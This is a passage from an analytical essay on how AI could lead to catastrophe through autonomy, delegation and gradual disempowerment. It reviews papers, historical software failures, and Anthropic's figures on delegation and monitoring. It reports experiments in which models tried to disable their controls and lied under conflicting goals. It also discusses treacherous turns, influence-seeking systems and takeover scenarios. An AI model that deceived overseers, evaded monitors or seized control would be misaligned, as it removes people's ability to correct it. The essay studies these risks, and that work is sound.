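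To reach this position, they collected descriptions of agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the benefits and harms under fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and asked how each would change as people gave up more control. They concluded that more autonomy can make an agent more helpful but also raises the risks to privacy, security and safety. For example, an agent that buys things for its user needs access to a bank account, which also lets it drain the account. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy.

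This is a careful analysis of what people had written about agents, but it contains no accident rates for agents at different levels. Its finding of no clear benefit is also weaker now than in February 2025, because people buy coding agents to write and run new code all day. The table puts such an agent at level 5 even in a sealed virtual machine, where it can't affect anything outside, but under the definition it isn't fully autonomous because it stays within constraints set in advance. The definition seems the better guide, since the danger depends on what the code can affect.

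Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use an older scale. A level 1 system achieves objectives that people set, a level 2 system also adapts to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. They define fully autonomous AI as a level 3 system without "responsible human oversight". A coding agent that writes its own code to fix a bug could therefore be at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale but near the bottom of this one. Although the two papers have similar titles, Mitchell and colleagues object to AI with unlimited means of pursuing a goal, while Adewumi and colleagues object to AI that chooses its own goals without supervision.

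Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments. The first, about existential risk, is that a system might replace the goal people gave it with one that is detrimental to humanity. They cite experiments in which leading models tried to disable the controls on them after being strongly nudged to pursue a goal. They also say that autonomous weapons at level 2 would be enough to pose an existential threat without responsible oversight, but they don't explain how such weapons would go from killing their targets to ending humanity.

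Their statistical evidence is weaker. The OECD's count of AI incidents in the news stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose above 600 after ChatGPT came out. But the ChatGPT of early 2023 answered questions and did almost nothing on its own. The count probably rose because more people were using AI and more journalists were writing about it, so it is not much evidence that autonomy is dangerous.

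### Supervising agents like employees

Adewumi and colleagues leave developers to work out what responsible oversight means in each case. The journalist Timothy B. Lee is more specific. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, he argues that the methods organisations use to supervise people will mostly work on agents too.

Lee first tried approving each step, but didn't find it very effective. Claude Code kept asking to run commands that Lee often didn't understand, and approving them was so tedious that Lee gave it blanket permission for many of them. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had warned in 2024 that organisations might also give up slow human checks, because those that kept them would lose out to those that cut them.

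Lee proposes limiting what an agent can access and checking its results instead of its steps. Security engineers call the first part the principle of least privilege. For example, a new employee gets a key to one office, not to the whole building. Employers can't apply this principle too strictly to people, because a worker does many different tasks in a week and nobody can foresee which files each task will need. It is easier to apply to software, because a company can start a fresh copy of the agent for every task, put it in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with only the files for that task, and delete it afterwards.

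The second part is to separate proposing a change from carrying it out. Many software companies already work this way. They run automatic tests, have an experienced developer read the new code, perhaps release it to 1% of users first, and record every change so that they can undo it. Lee expects such reviews to survive competition, because carrying out a plan usually takes much longer than reviewing it. Even if an agent could design a factory in five minutes, building it would take months or years, so a month of review would add little to the total time. The review would also be useful however clever the designer was, because a chief executive might realise only on seeing the blueprint that the original instructions left out an important goal.

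This approach doesn't require anyone to know the agent's motives. A spending limit works on both an honest agent that makes a mistake and a dishonest one that tries to steal. Lee accepts research showing that models will sometimes lie and pursue hidden agendas when experimenters give them conflicting goals, but points out that organisations have always had to guard against employees who do the same.

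The factory example works because factories take a long time to build. A trading program can buy a share in a fraction of a second, and a country under missile attack has only minutes to respond. Nobody can spend a month reviewing either decision, so people have to set effective limits in advance.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same idea part of a broader view of how AI will develop. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades but remained tools. (They revised their position in 2026, as a later section describes.)

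Narayanan and Kapoor think that talk of "intelligence" blurs the difference between capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Grace, they attribute modern humans' power to knowledge and tools rather than to biology. Losing control of AI would take two steps. Capable systems would have to gain a great deal of power, and powerful systems would have to act against people. Supporters of the capability view doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to prevent the second by aligning the systems, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first. Although they expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, they think people can decide how much power AI systems get.

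Part of their evidence is that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The program AlphaZero could learn games such as chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms nobody, while self-driving cars took more than two decades of road testing.

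Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples fits their case less well. The company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to explain why organisations are cautious about complex models, but hospitals had started using the tool before anyone found the fault.

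Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. Factory workers made a similar shift to operating and monitoring machines when manual work was automated. Like Lee, they don't think people should approve every action, because the approver either starts approving actions without checking them or loses to a competitor who has dropped the approvals. They prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, actions that people can reverse, and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

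They think companies will mostly want these controls anyway, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Waymo, the most cautious of four self-driving car companies they discuss, became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media turned out differently. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whose product failed, but researchers still argue about what harm recommendation algorithms do. So market pressure will probably work only where people can see the harm and trace it to a company.

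Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that takes its instructions too literally when told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anybody puts it in charge of something important. Like Thorstad's test of GPT-4o, this example addresses the worry about careless systems but not the one about the treacherous turn. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the deception involved in a treacherous turn as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining a system's internals and using other AI to detect it.

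### Simple software with authority

On the night of 25–26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning. According to Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016), the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning because a real first strike would probably have involved far more than five missiles and the system couldn't detect the missiles' jet trails. Ground-based radar also showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. Petrov reported a false alarm.

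Petrov may not have been the only person who could have kept the false alarm from leading to a launch, because an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. The common claim that he saved the world may therefore be overstated. Podvig (2025) argues that to understand the danger of such accidents, one must know the nuclear doctrine and command procedures around them. The software could raise an alarm but had no authority to launch anything. Supervision therefore worked, and the case supports the autonomy view only by showing what might have happened without it.

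American systems raised false alarms too. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a military exercise tape into the warning computers. According to a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, didn't wake his wife because he reckoned everyone would be dead in half an hour. Mitchell and colleagues describe a 1980 alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people found the error by comparing different warning systems.

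Unlike the warning systems, trading software has authority to act. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report, which says the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If the market traded 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. Volume tends to rise in a panic, so this rule can make a program sell faster just as buyers are disappearing.

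The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who usually buy and resell within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they couldn't absorb the sale. By 2:45:28 less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised after the pause and had almost fully recovered by 3:08. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in other securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*.

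The selling program was extremely simple, which supports the autonomy view. But another program stopped the fall, which counts against the view that safety always requires a person in control at the time. Nobody could have understood the situation and stepped in within seconds. People supervised beforehand, by deciding under what conditions the exchange should halt.

Knight Capital had no such halt. Knight was a brokerage that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, and on 1 August 2012 one of its programs made trades that cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, explained the cause in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.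 This function used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter and didn't retest the function.

In July 2012 a technician copied new code to seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old function. When trading opened on 1 August, customers' orders turned on the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion worth of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion worth of others, and it eventually lost about $10 million for each of those 45 minutes.

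Knight's staff had chances to notice the error. The firm's computers sent them 97 e-mails about it before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading.

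Of the three cases, Knight's is the best evidence for the autonomy view. A program that couldn't detect when it had finished its task nearly bankrupted a large company, because it could commit the company's money without human approval. Finextra reported that a group of investors had to rescue the firm.

### Could such failures become existential?

Knight's loss would have to be more than 2,000 times larger to reach the $1 trillion threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and even a trillion-dollar loss isn't permanent. The damage in 2010 and 2012 stayed limited because exchanges could pause trading and cancel trades, Knight could lose only so much before it went bankrupt, and the software didn't resist when people tried to fix it. A failure is irreversible only if it does its damage before people can stop it and destroys what they would need to recover. People have given software authority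 over very few systems whose failure could do both.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest exception because nobody can undo a nuclear strike, and the strike would destroy many of the institutions that would organise a recovery. An automatic launch-on-warning system could start a nuclear war even if it ran software from 1983. False alarms aren't rare enough to ignore. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams et al., 2014) describes a series of "disturbing close calls" since 1945.

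To illustrate how much the human check could matter, suppose a convincing false alarm happens on average once every 50 years. With an automatic launch system, the chance of at least one accidental launch in a century would be 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. If people caught 99 of every 100 false alarms, the chance would be about 2%.

Even this example has limits as an argument about AI. A nuclear war could kill vast numbers of people without causing extinction or permanent collapse, so it might not be an existential catastrophe in the sense used here. One could also classify it as a nuclear risk rather than an AI risk. And Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so the most developed version of this view doesn't cover the strongest example for it.

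### Many copies of the same model

Supporters of the autonomy view can reply that past failures stayed small partly because organisations ran different software. Knight's rivals didn't have the same forgotten function on their servers. If thousands of organisations use agents built on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of them at once.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an agent that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals have a failure on a typical day, and almost never more than thirty. If the failures all come from one shared flaw, all 1,000 hospitals have a failure on the same one day in 100, and none do on the other 99. The average number of failures is the same, but when only a few hospitals are affected, the others can take their patients.

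Narayanan and Kapoor similarly concede that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, though they see the concentration of power in one company as the bigger problem. Failures can also spread between systems that don't share a model. In the flash crash, firms running different programs got into trouble together because they were trading in the same market.

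Correlation makes a global disaster much easier to imagine, but it doesn't make the disaster permanent. Companies can restore data from backups, and a developer can send a repair to every customer who received the flaw. A misaligned shared model is more worrying, because its copies would have the same wrong aims as well as the same bugs, and might work together against the repair. How well they could do that depends on how capable they are.

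### Systems that can get round the limits

The main objection to the autonomy view comes from the capability view, which holds that a sufficiently capable system can expand its own permissions. The first reader to comment on Lee's essay raised this objection to both sandboxes and human approval.

Lee responds in the essay's last paragraph by doubting that superintelligence or a very rapid takeoff will happen, so Lee's confidence in supervision depends on a forecast about capability. Someone with a different forecast could accept everything Lee says about least privilege and still expect it to fail.

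Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them, because the people guarding a system can use AI too. The guards can also inspect the system's internals and set up several layers of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that published tests of AI persuasion involved only small sacrifices, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity, so the tests don't show whether an AI could persuade a guard to do something dangerous.

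The prediction about persuasion may be right, but without good tests it offers the guards little reassurance. The correlation that supporters of this view warn about is also a problem for the point about AI assistance. If the AI helping the guards is a copy or close relative of the system they are guarding, it may have the same blind spots or the same aims. The guards would then need a helper they had some independent reason to trust.

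Mitchell and colleagues would answer the objection differently, because they oppose building fully autonomous agents at all, on the grounds that such agents could override human control. They say that if anyone develops AGI, people should keep some control over it, and they call for new methods of verifying that an agent can't override the limits people set. If nobody finds such methods for a very capable system, the only way to follow their advice is not to build it. In that case, a ban on full autonomy also limits capability, and the two views recommend the same thing.

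Another reader of Understanding AI suggested that AI systems will probably come up with strategies that people struggle to fully understand. The person in charge would then have to either trust the system blindly or give up whatever the strategy would have gained. If they trusted it, the system would in effect have made the decision, even though a person signed it and every restriction was still in place.

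## The case that capability brings the handover about

A manager who can't follow an AI system's strategy faces a dilemma about whether to trust it only if the strategy is better than anything people could have devised. So the capability view and the autonomy view may describe two stages of the same process. Companies build more capable systems, and people find them useful and so give the systems more authority and check them less. There would then be little point in arguing about which stage is the main danger, because the first leads to the second.

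This view predicts that people will delegate more as AI systems improve, even if nobody tricks or forces them, and will find it increasingly hard to take the authority back. It also implies that limits on autonomy won't last unless something offsets the profit from removing them.

### Why a system might not need to seize control

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) sets out this chain step by step. It is part of a series whose individual authors don't speak for the whole institute. It argues against optimists who think people will keep AI out of critical systems or, failing that, remove it before it does serious harm. It predicts that people will instead "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically".

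The first step is ordinary adoption. In 2016 Google used AI from its subsidiary DeepMind to cut the energy used to cool its servers by 40%. Once a company is used to a saving like that, it treats the lower bill as normal. AI companies now let their models write and run code, although safety researchers used to debate how strictly developers would isolate advanced systems, perhaps with one text channel to a few trusted staff. Customers rush to connect the models to every tool and database they have, and they usually pick the best model they can afford. MIRI concludes that the first system powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably already be running many parts of the economy.

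If this is right, the capability view no longer depends on its most doubtful scenario, in which a confined system persuades a guard to let it out. But the conclusion depends on how fast AI progresses. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano notes in *What failure looks like* (2019) that faster progress makes broad deployment less likely. A system that went from useful to dangerous in a few weeks might still be inside one laboratory when it became dangerous.

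### The two trading firms

MIRI's second step explains why people would stop checking AI systems' recommendations. Two investment firms use equally good AI systems to choose trades. One has a team that studies each recommendation, asks the system to explain it and runs tests before acting. The other does whatever its system recommends. If the systems reliably beat human traders, the second firm earns far more, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

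Algebra shows when this happens. Suppose each system proposes *n* trades a day and each trade earns *b* on average. The careful firm's staff can review only *r* trades a day. Each unreviewed trade has a chance *q* of causing a loss *L*. Assume that review prevents every such loss, which favors the careful firm, since real reviewers miss things.

| | Trades per day | Gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
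| Careful firm | *r* | *rb* | 0 |
| Careless firm | *n* | *nb* | *nqL* |

Skipping review pays when *nb* − *nqL* is greater than *rb*, or

(*n* − *r*)*b* > *nqL*.

The left side is the profit on the trades that the careful firm had no time to review, and the right side is the expected cost of accidents. In an invented example, each firm's system proposes 1,000 trades a day, each with a profit of $100. The careful firm makes only the 50 trades it can review, and earns $5,000 a day. The careless firm makes all 1,000 without review and earns $100,000. If one unreviewed trade in 10,000 loses $500,000, the careless firm's expected loss is $50,000 a day, which leaves it with ten times the careful firm's profit. Skipping review becomes the less profitable choice only if the loss from each accident exceeds $950,000.

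Dividing both sides by *n* shows what a better system changes:

*b*(1 − *r*/*n*) > *qL*.

As a system gets faster, *r*/*n* shrinks towards zero, and the condition becomes that an average trade earns more than it risks. Early increases in speed matter most. The factor in brackets is 0.5 for a firm that can review half its trades, and already 0.95 for one that can review 50 in 1,000. After that, greater capability makes skipping review more attractive mainly by raising the gain from each trade or lowering the chance of a loss.

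The chance of a loss is also the number a firm knows least about. If one trade in ten million were disastrous, a firm making 1,000 trades a day, 250 days a year, would wait 40 years on average for its first disaster. Its records could look perfect for decades, as could those of a firm whose system was waiting to make a treacherous turn.

So far the firm has paid for its own accidents. If it pays only a share *s* of each loss and other people pay the rest, it skips review when

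(*n* − *r*)*b* > *nqsL*.

If the loss in the example rises to $5 million and the firm bears a tenth of it, the firm still expects to lose $50,000 a day and still comes out $45,000 ahead of its careful rival. Society as a whole gains $95,000 a day from the extra trades but expects to lose $500,000, so it is $405,000 a day worse off. Bankruptcy creates a similar gap between the firm's loss and society's even where the law holds firms fully responsible, because a firm can't pay out more than it owns. An existential catastrophe is the extreme case, since almost all of the loss would fall on people outside the firm and no court would remain to award damages. The market pressure that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on is therefore weakest against the worst outcomes.

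MIRI's example leaves out a third kind of firm, which lets routine trades go through and uses its 50 reviews on the trades most likely to go badly wrong. If those 50 trades account for 80% of the expected loss, and the firm pays for its own accidents at the original $500,000 each, it loses only $10,000 a day on average and makes $90,000, more than either of the other firms. Competition then favours the firm that uses human attention best, much as Lee recommends doing for agents.

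The third firm needs to know in advance which trades are dangerous, and MIRI expects that to get harder. A dog with an upset stomach would never guess that the cure involves antibiotics from an Amazonian fungus and German steel scalpels. A superintelligent system's plan to cure cancer might look just as strange to people, who would then have trouble telling the risky steps from the harmless ones.

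### The rising cost of switching off

The third step is that people may find it hard to stop even if they notice a problem. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights instead. MIRI thinks people already depend on AI about as much as Americans depended on electricity in 1931. Switching off AI in an emergency would also require rival parties and rival countries to agree that the emergency was real.

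The last step in MIRI's argument is about timing. MIRI gives the example of a hospital that saves 100 lives a week, then adopts AI and saves 200. Going back to 100, which used to be normal, would now mean letting 100 patients a week die who could have lived. With each better system, going back would mean more deaths, and at each stage respectable experts can argue that one more step is safe.

Switching the system off can sometimes save more lives than keeping it on. If 10,000 such hospitals used it, a million more people would die in a week without it. Switching it off for that week would still save lives on average if doing so prevented more than a 1 in 8,000 chance of killing all eight billion people. But experts disagree about the danger by much more than a factor of 8,000, and the patients in the hospitals are identifiable people. MIRI's prediction of deadlock seems reasonable for a threat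 that many people don't believe in.

The hospital example is less convincing about any particular system, because it compares the AI with having no AI at all. MIRI itself mentions that AI is making it cheaper to replace one piece of software with another. A hospital that distrusted its newest system could go back to last year's, or buy a competitor's, and might save 190 people a week instead of 200. This fallback fails if all the available systems share the fault. Still, it suggests that how much is lost by switching a system off depends partly on preparation, as it did for the exchange that halted trading in the flash crash.

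Christiano is more pessimistic about a later stage. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined that people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the systems could clearly stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Unlike MIRI's deadlock among humans, which could happen with perfectly obedient machines, this one requires machines that are misaligned as well as powerful.

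### How much people delegate now

Anthropic is a useful test of this view because it both builds AI and relies on it heavily. In *When AI builds itself*, the company says it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves" because delegation speeds up its work, which is the reason this view predicts.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 items. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.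 "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The 26% figure was for August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

The same announcement showed that people do little of the checking themselves. In August, an automatic monitor examined more than a billion decisions by agents before they took effect and blocked about 0.002% (roughly 20,000). A second monitor, which looks at finished work, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people reviewed the 50 or so with the highest priority. Staff presumably also look at the work they asked for, but software does most of the reviewing, and *n* is much larger and *r* much smaller than in the trading example.

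The 26% figure measures who does the work, not who has authority over it. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without deciding anything important, or lead only 5% and still choose the training data for its successor. The hospital argument depends on whether Anthropic's staff could still do the work if they switched Claude off, and the figure doesn't measure that either. A company that makes AI may also be a poor guide to how insurers or ministries will use it.

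Anthropic's earlier study of agents, from February 2026, suggests that delegation depends on more than capability. It measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked something or was interrupted. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and then shortened somewhat. If capability alone drove delegation, the length should have jumped with each new model, but it rose smoothly. Anthropic suggests that users were building up trust and trying more ambitious work. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with around 750 sessions.

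So people were giving models less freedom than the models could handle, a gap Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang". This supports the claim that capability comes first and authority follows, but the delay can be long, and authority depends on users' habits as well as the models' performance. Users who trusted the agent more didn't always pay less attention to it. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that they had moved from approving steps to watching for trouble.

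In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, people had some part in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. This is what we would expect from the trading example, since complex tasks have more steps to review. The percentages are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

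Some of these agents handle money and correspondence. One group of actions, trading cryptocurrency for profit, scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy. Other agents sent meeting reminders or watched an inbox for urgent messages. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades took place. It judged only 0.8% of all the actions irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. It also scored each action separately, so it could miss a plan made of harmless-looking steps.

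Delegation doesn't always increase. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 found that in November 2025 the share of Claude.ai conversations in which people worked through a task with Claude rose to 52%, while the share in which they handed the task over fell to 45%. Usage statistics can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic found that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but that figure doesn't show how much of that time they spend carefully directing it and how much they spend approving its actions without checking them.

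None of these figures measures whether humanity is losing influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes measures that would come closer, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised.

### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues want such measures because they think people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever acted against them. MIRI's essay still ends with a system whose goals are incompatible with human survival. Several other writers have tried to explain how the handover could be catastrophic without such a system, or at least long before one exists.

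Christiano argues that trial and error is a good way to find out what will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but a bad way to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score that answer quickly. He expects AI to make people much better at reaching goals whose results can be measured quickly. A police force that rewards its systems for reducing complaints may at first get less crime, and later get hidden failures and citizens who are afraid to complain. People will notice such problems and choose better measures for a while, until the economy is too complicated for them to understand what is going wrong. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong. In his later talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he describes a world in which very few humans understand the most important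 domains.

In the other half of Christiano's story, training sometimes produces systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as doing so gains them more influence. During a war or a natural disaster, many automated systems might fail together and not recover, or generals might give an order and find that nothing happens. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers thought the story involved no robot armies. Christiano agreed that a takeover by robots would follow, perhaps within about a year. He had concentrated on the earlier period because people could still have done something then. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

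Andrew Critch, the co-author of ARCHES, emphasizes competition. In the scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than human-run banks can follow, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Consumers get plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

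Critch tells the story three times. The software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies until some countries relax their rules to attract business and the others have to follow. Critch's point is that all three end the same way. Making one company's AI safe, or closing that company, might not change where the economy is heading. Similarly, if one member of a group walking to a restaurant wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

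Competition explains why the companies automate, but it doesn't by itself explain why they use up the water. A company whose systems truly served its shareholders could automate just as fully and still spend its profits on what the shareholders want, which presumably includes having water to drink. Critch's story also assumes that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training. Without that assumption, the water could still run out if each company served its own shareholders while damaging a resource that everyone shares, as fishing fleets do when they overfish a sea. Every system could then be aligned with its owner and the outcome could still be terrible, because others would bear most of the loss, as they do when the trading firm skips review.

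Society might also become too fragile to survive a shock. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt large-scale event ends or cripples humanity, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. In the paper's example, set in 2040, four problems make one another harder to fix: fabricated evidence has made public debate almost impossible, attacks through household devices threaten power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

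Kasirzadeh's distinction helpfully separates the speed of a catastrophe from its severity. Capability matters less in her scenario than in MIRI's, since fairly ordinary systems could do most of the damage, some of it at the command of criminals and governments. It is also harder to show that her scenario would end in permanent collapse. Societies have recovered from economic ruin and from tyranny, so the scenario needs some reason why the society it describes would not.

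Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they have needed people to function. Voting and consumer choice help, but much of people's influence comes from being needed.

| System | What ties it to people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, who then spend their wages | Income goes to the owners of AI, and firms produce for whoever has money |
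| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so an idea that ruins its hosts tends to die out | AI systems create and spread ideas, and the harm to people no longer limits them |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate | Taxes come from AI profits, and AI does much of the policing and administration |

For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. If labour's share fell to 6% while the economy grew tenfold, workers would earn as much in total as before, but they could buy only a tenth of their former share of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and it might feel like prosperity. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. People might not get much warning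 from wages, because in the economic model that Kulveit and colleagues illustrate, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete.

Their evidence on culture is thinner. Their example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data for later models, and other companies' models can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. This shows an idea passing from one model to another, but people did most of the spreading because they found the persona entertaining.

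AI could make states more like countries that live on oil revenue, where the government has less reason to listen to its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its citizens to work. AI could remove a government's need for its citizens' work. It could also remove an older safeguard by replacing soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

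Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a healthy state tried to correct a failing economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. The state wouldn't necessarily abuse its position, but recovery could be difficult because people who wanted to reverse the change would have little left to bargain with.

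### Would people let it happen?

For decades, people have used software that outperforms them without being disempowered by it. Calculators beat everyone at arithmetic, but accountants still decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to decide when and how to use them, whereas AI may make those decisions too. The steady 60% labour share is consistent with both positions. It shows that a century of automation didn't make workers unnecessary, but we can't infer from it what happens once a machine can do whatever new work people would have moved into. The development to watch is whether people keep finding valuable work that they do better than AI.

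Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that hardly anyone in the gradual scenarios fights back. Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow them down. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. People who expect AI to take away their livelihoods may form movements, change laws or start serious conflicts well before the technology arrives.

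Jedlička's argument is a fair criticism of any scenario that includes no strikes or elections. IT之家's report on Claude's share of Anthropic's research noted that even the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. Yet that share had grown from under 1% to 26% in the preceding six months. Strikes, boycotts and tax revolts also work because somebody needs the people who take part in them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance is strongest early and weakens as the reasons for it grow. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

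The law could reserve certain decisions for people. In the trading example, the careless firm gains $45,000 a day by skipping review. A $1 million fine with a 5% chance of detection each day would cost it an average of $50,000 a day, making it unprofitable to skip review. Competition is also weaker in some fields, such as the courts, where a court that takes a month to reach a verdict doesn't lose cases to a faster one. Requirements for human decisions will therefore probably last longest in courts and elections, and be hardest to keep in trading and war, where a foreign rival may not have the same rules.

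A law can more easily require people to approve an AI system's decisions than to exercise judgement about them. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still vote on every bill but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action an agent takes because, it says, they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though its data on experienced users partly support it. A rule that limited what a system could do without the involvement of a court or parliament would be harder to satisfy with perfunctory approval.

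Finally, AI systems that were really on people's side could warn them. Shulman made a similar point to Christiano, arguing that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it at once to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulative social media, so he considered the in-between scenarios unstable and expected things to go either very well or very badly. This is a strong reply to the part of the story that depends on confusion, but a weaker one to the part that depends on competition, because a firm that has heard the warning still loses money if it slows down alone. Aligned systems might help there too, by negotiating agreements between rivals and checking that they keep them.

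Christiano's worry about measurement also applies to the warnings. A system trained to produce answers people rate highly may learn to reassure them. Even an honest system warns only the person it works for. It may accurately tell a few owners that they are getting richer and more powerful while everyone else loses influence, and those owners may be quite happy with that.

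## The case that people using AI are the main danger

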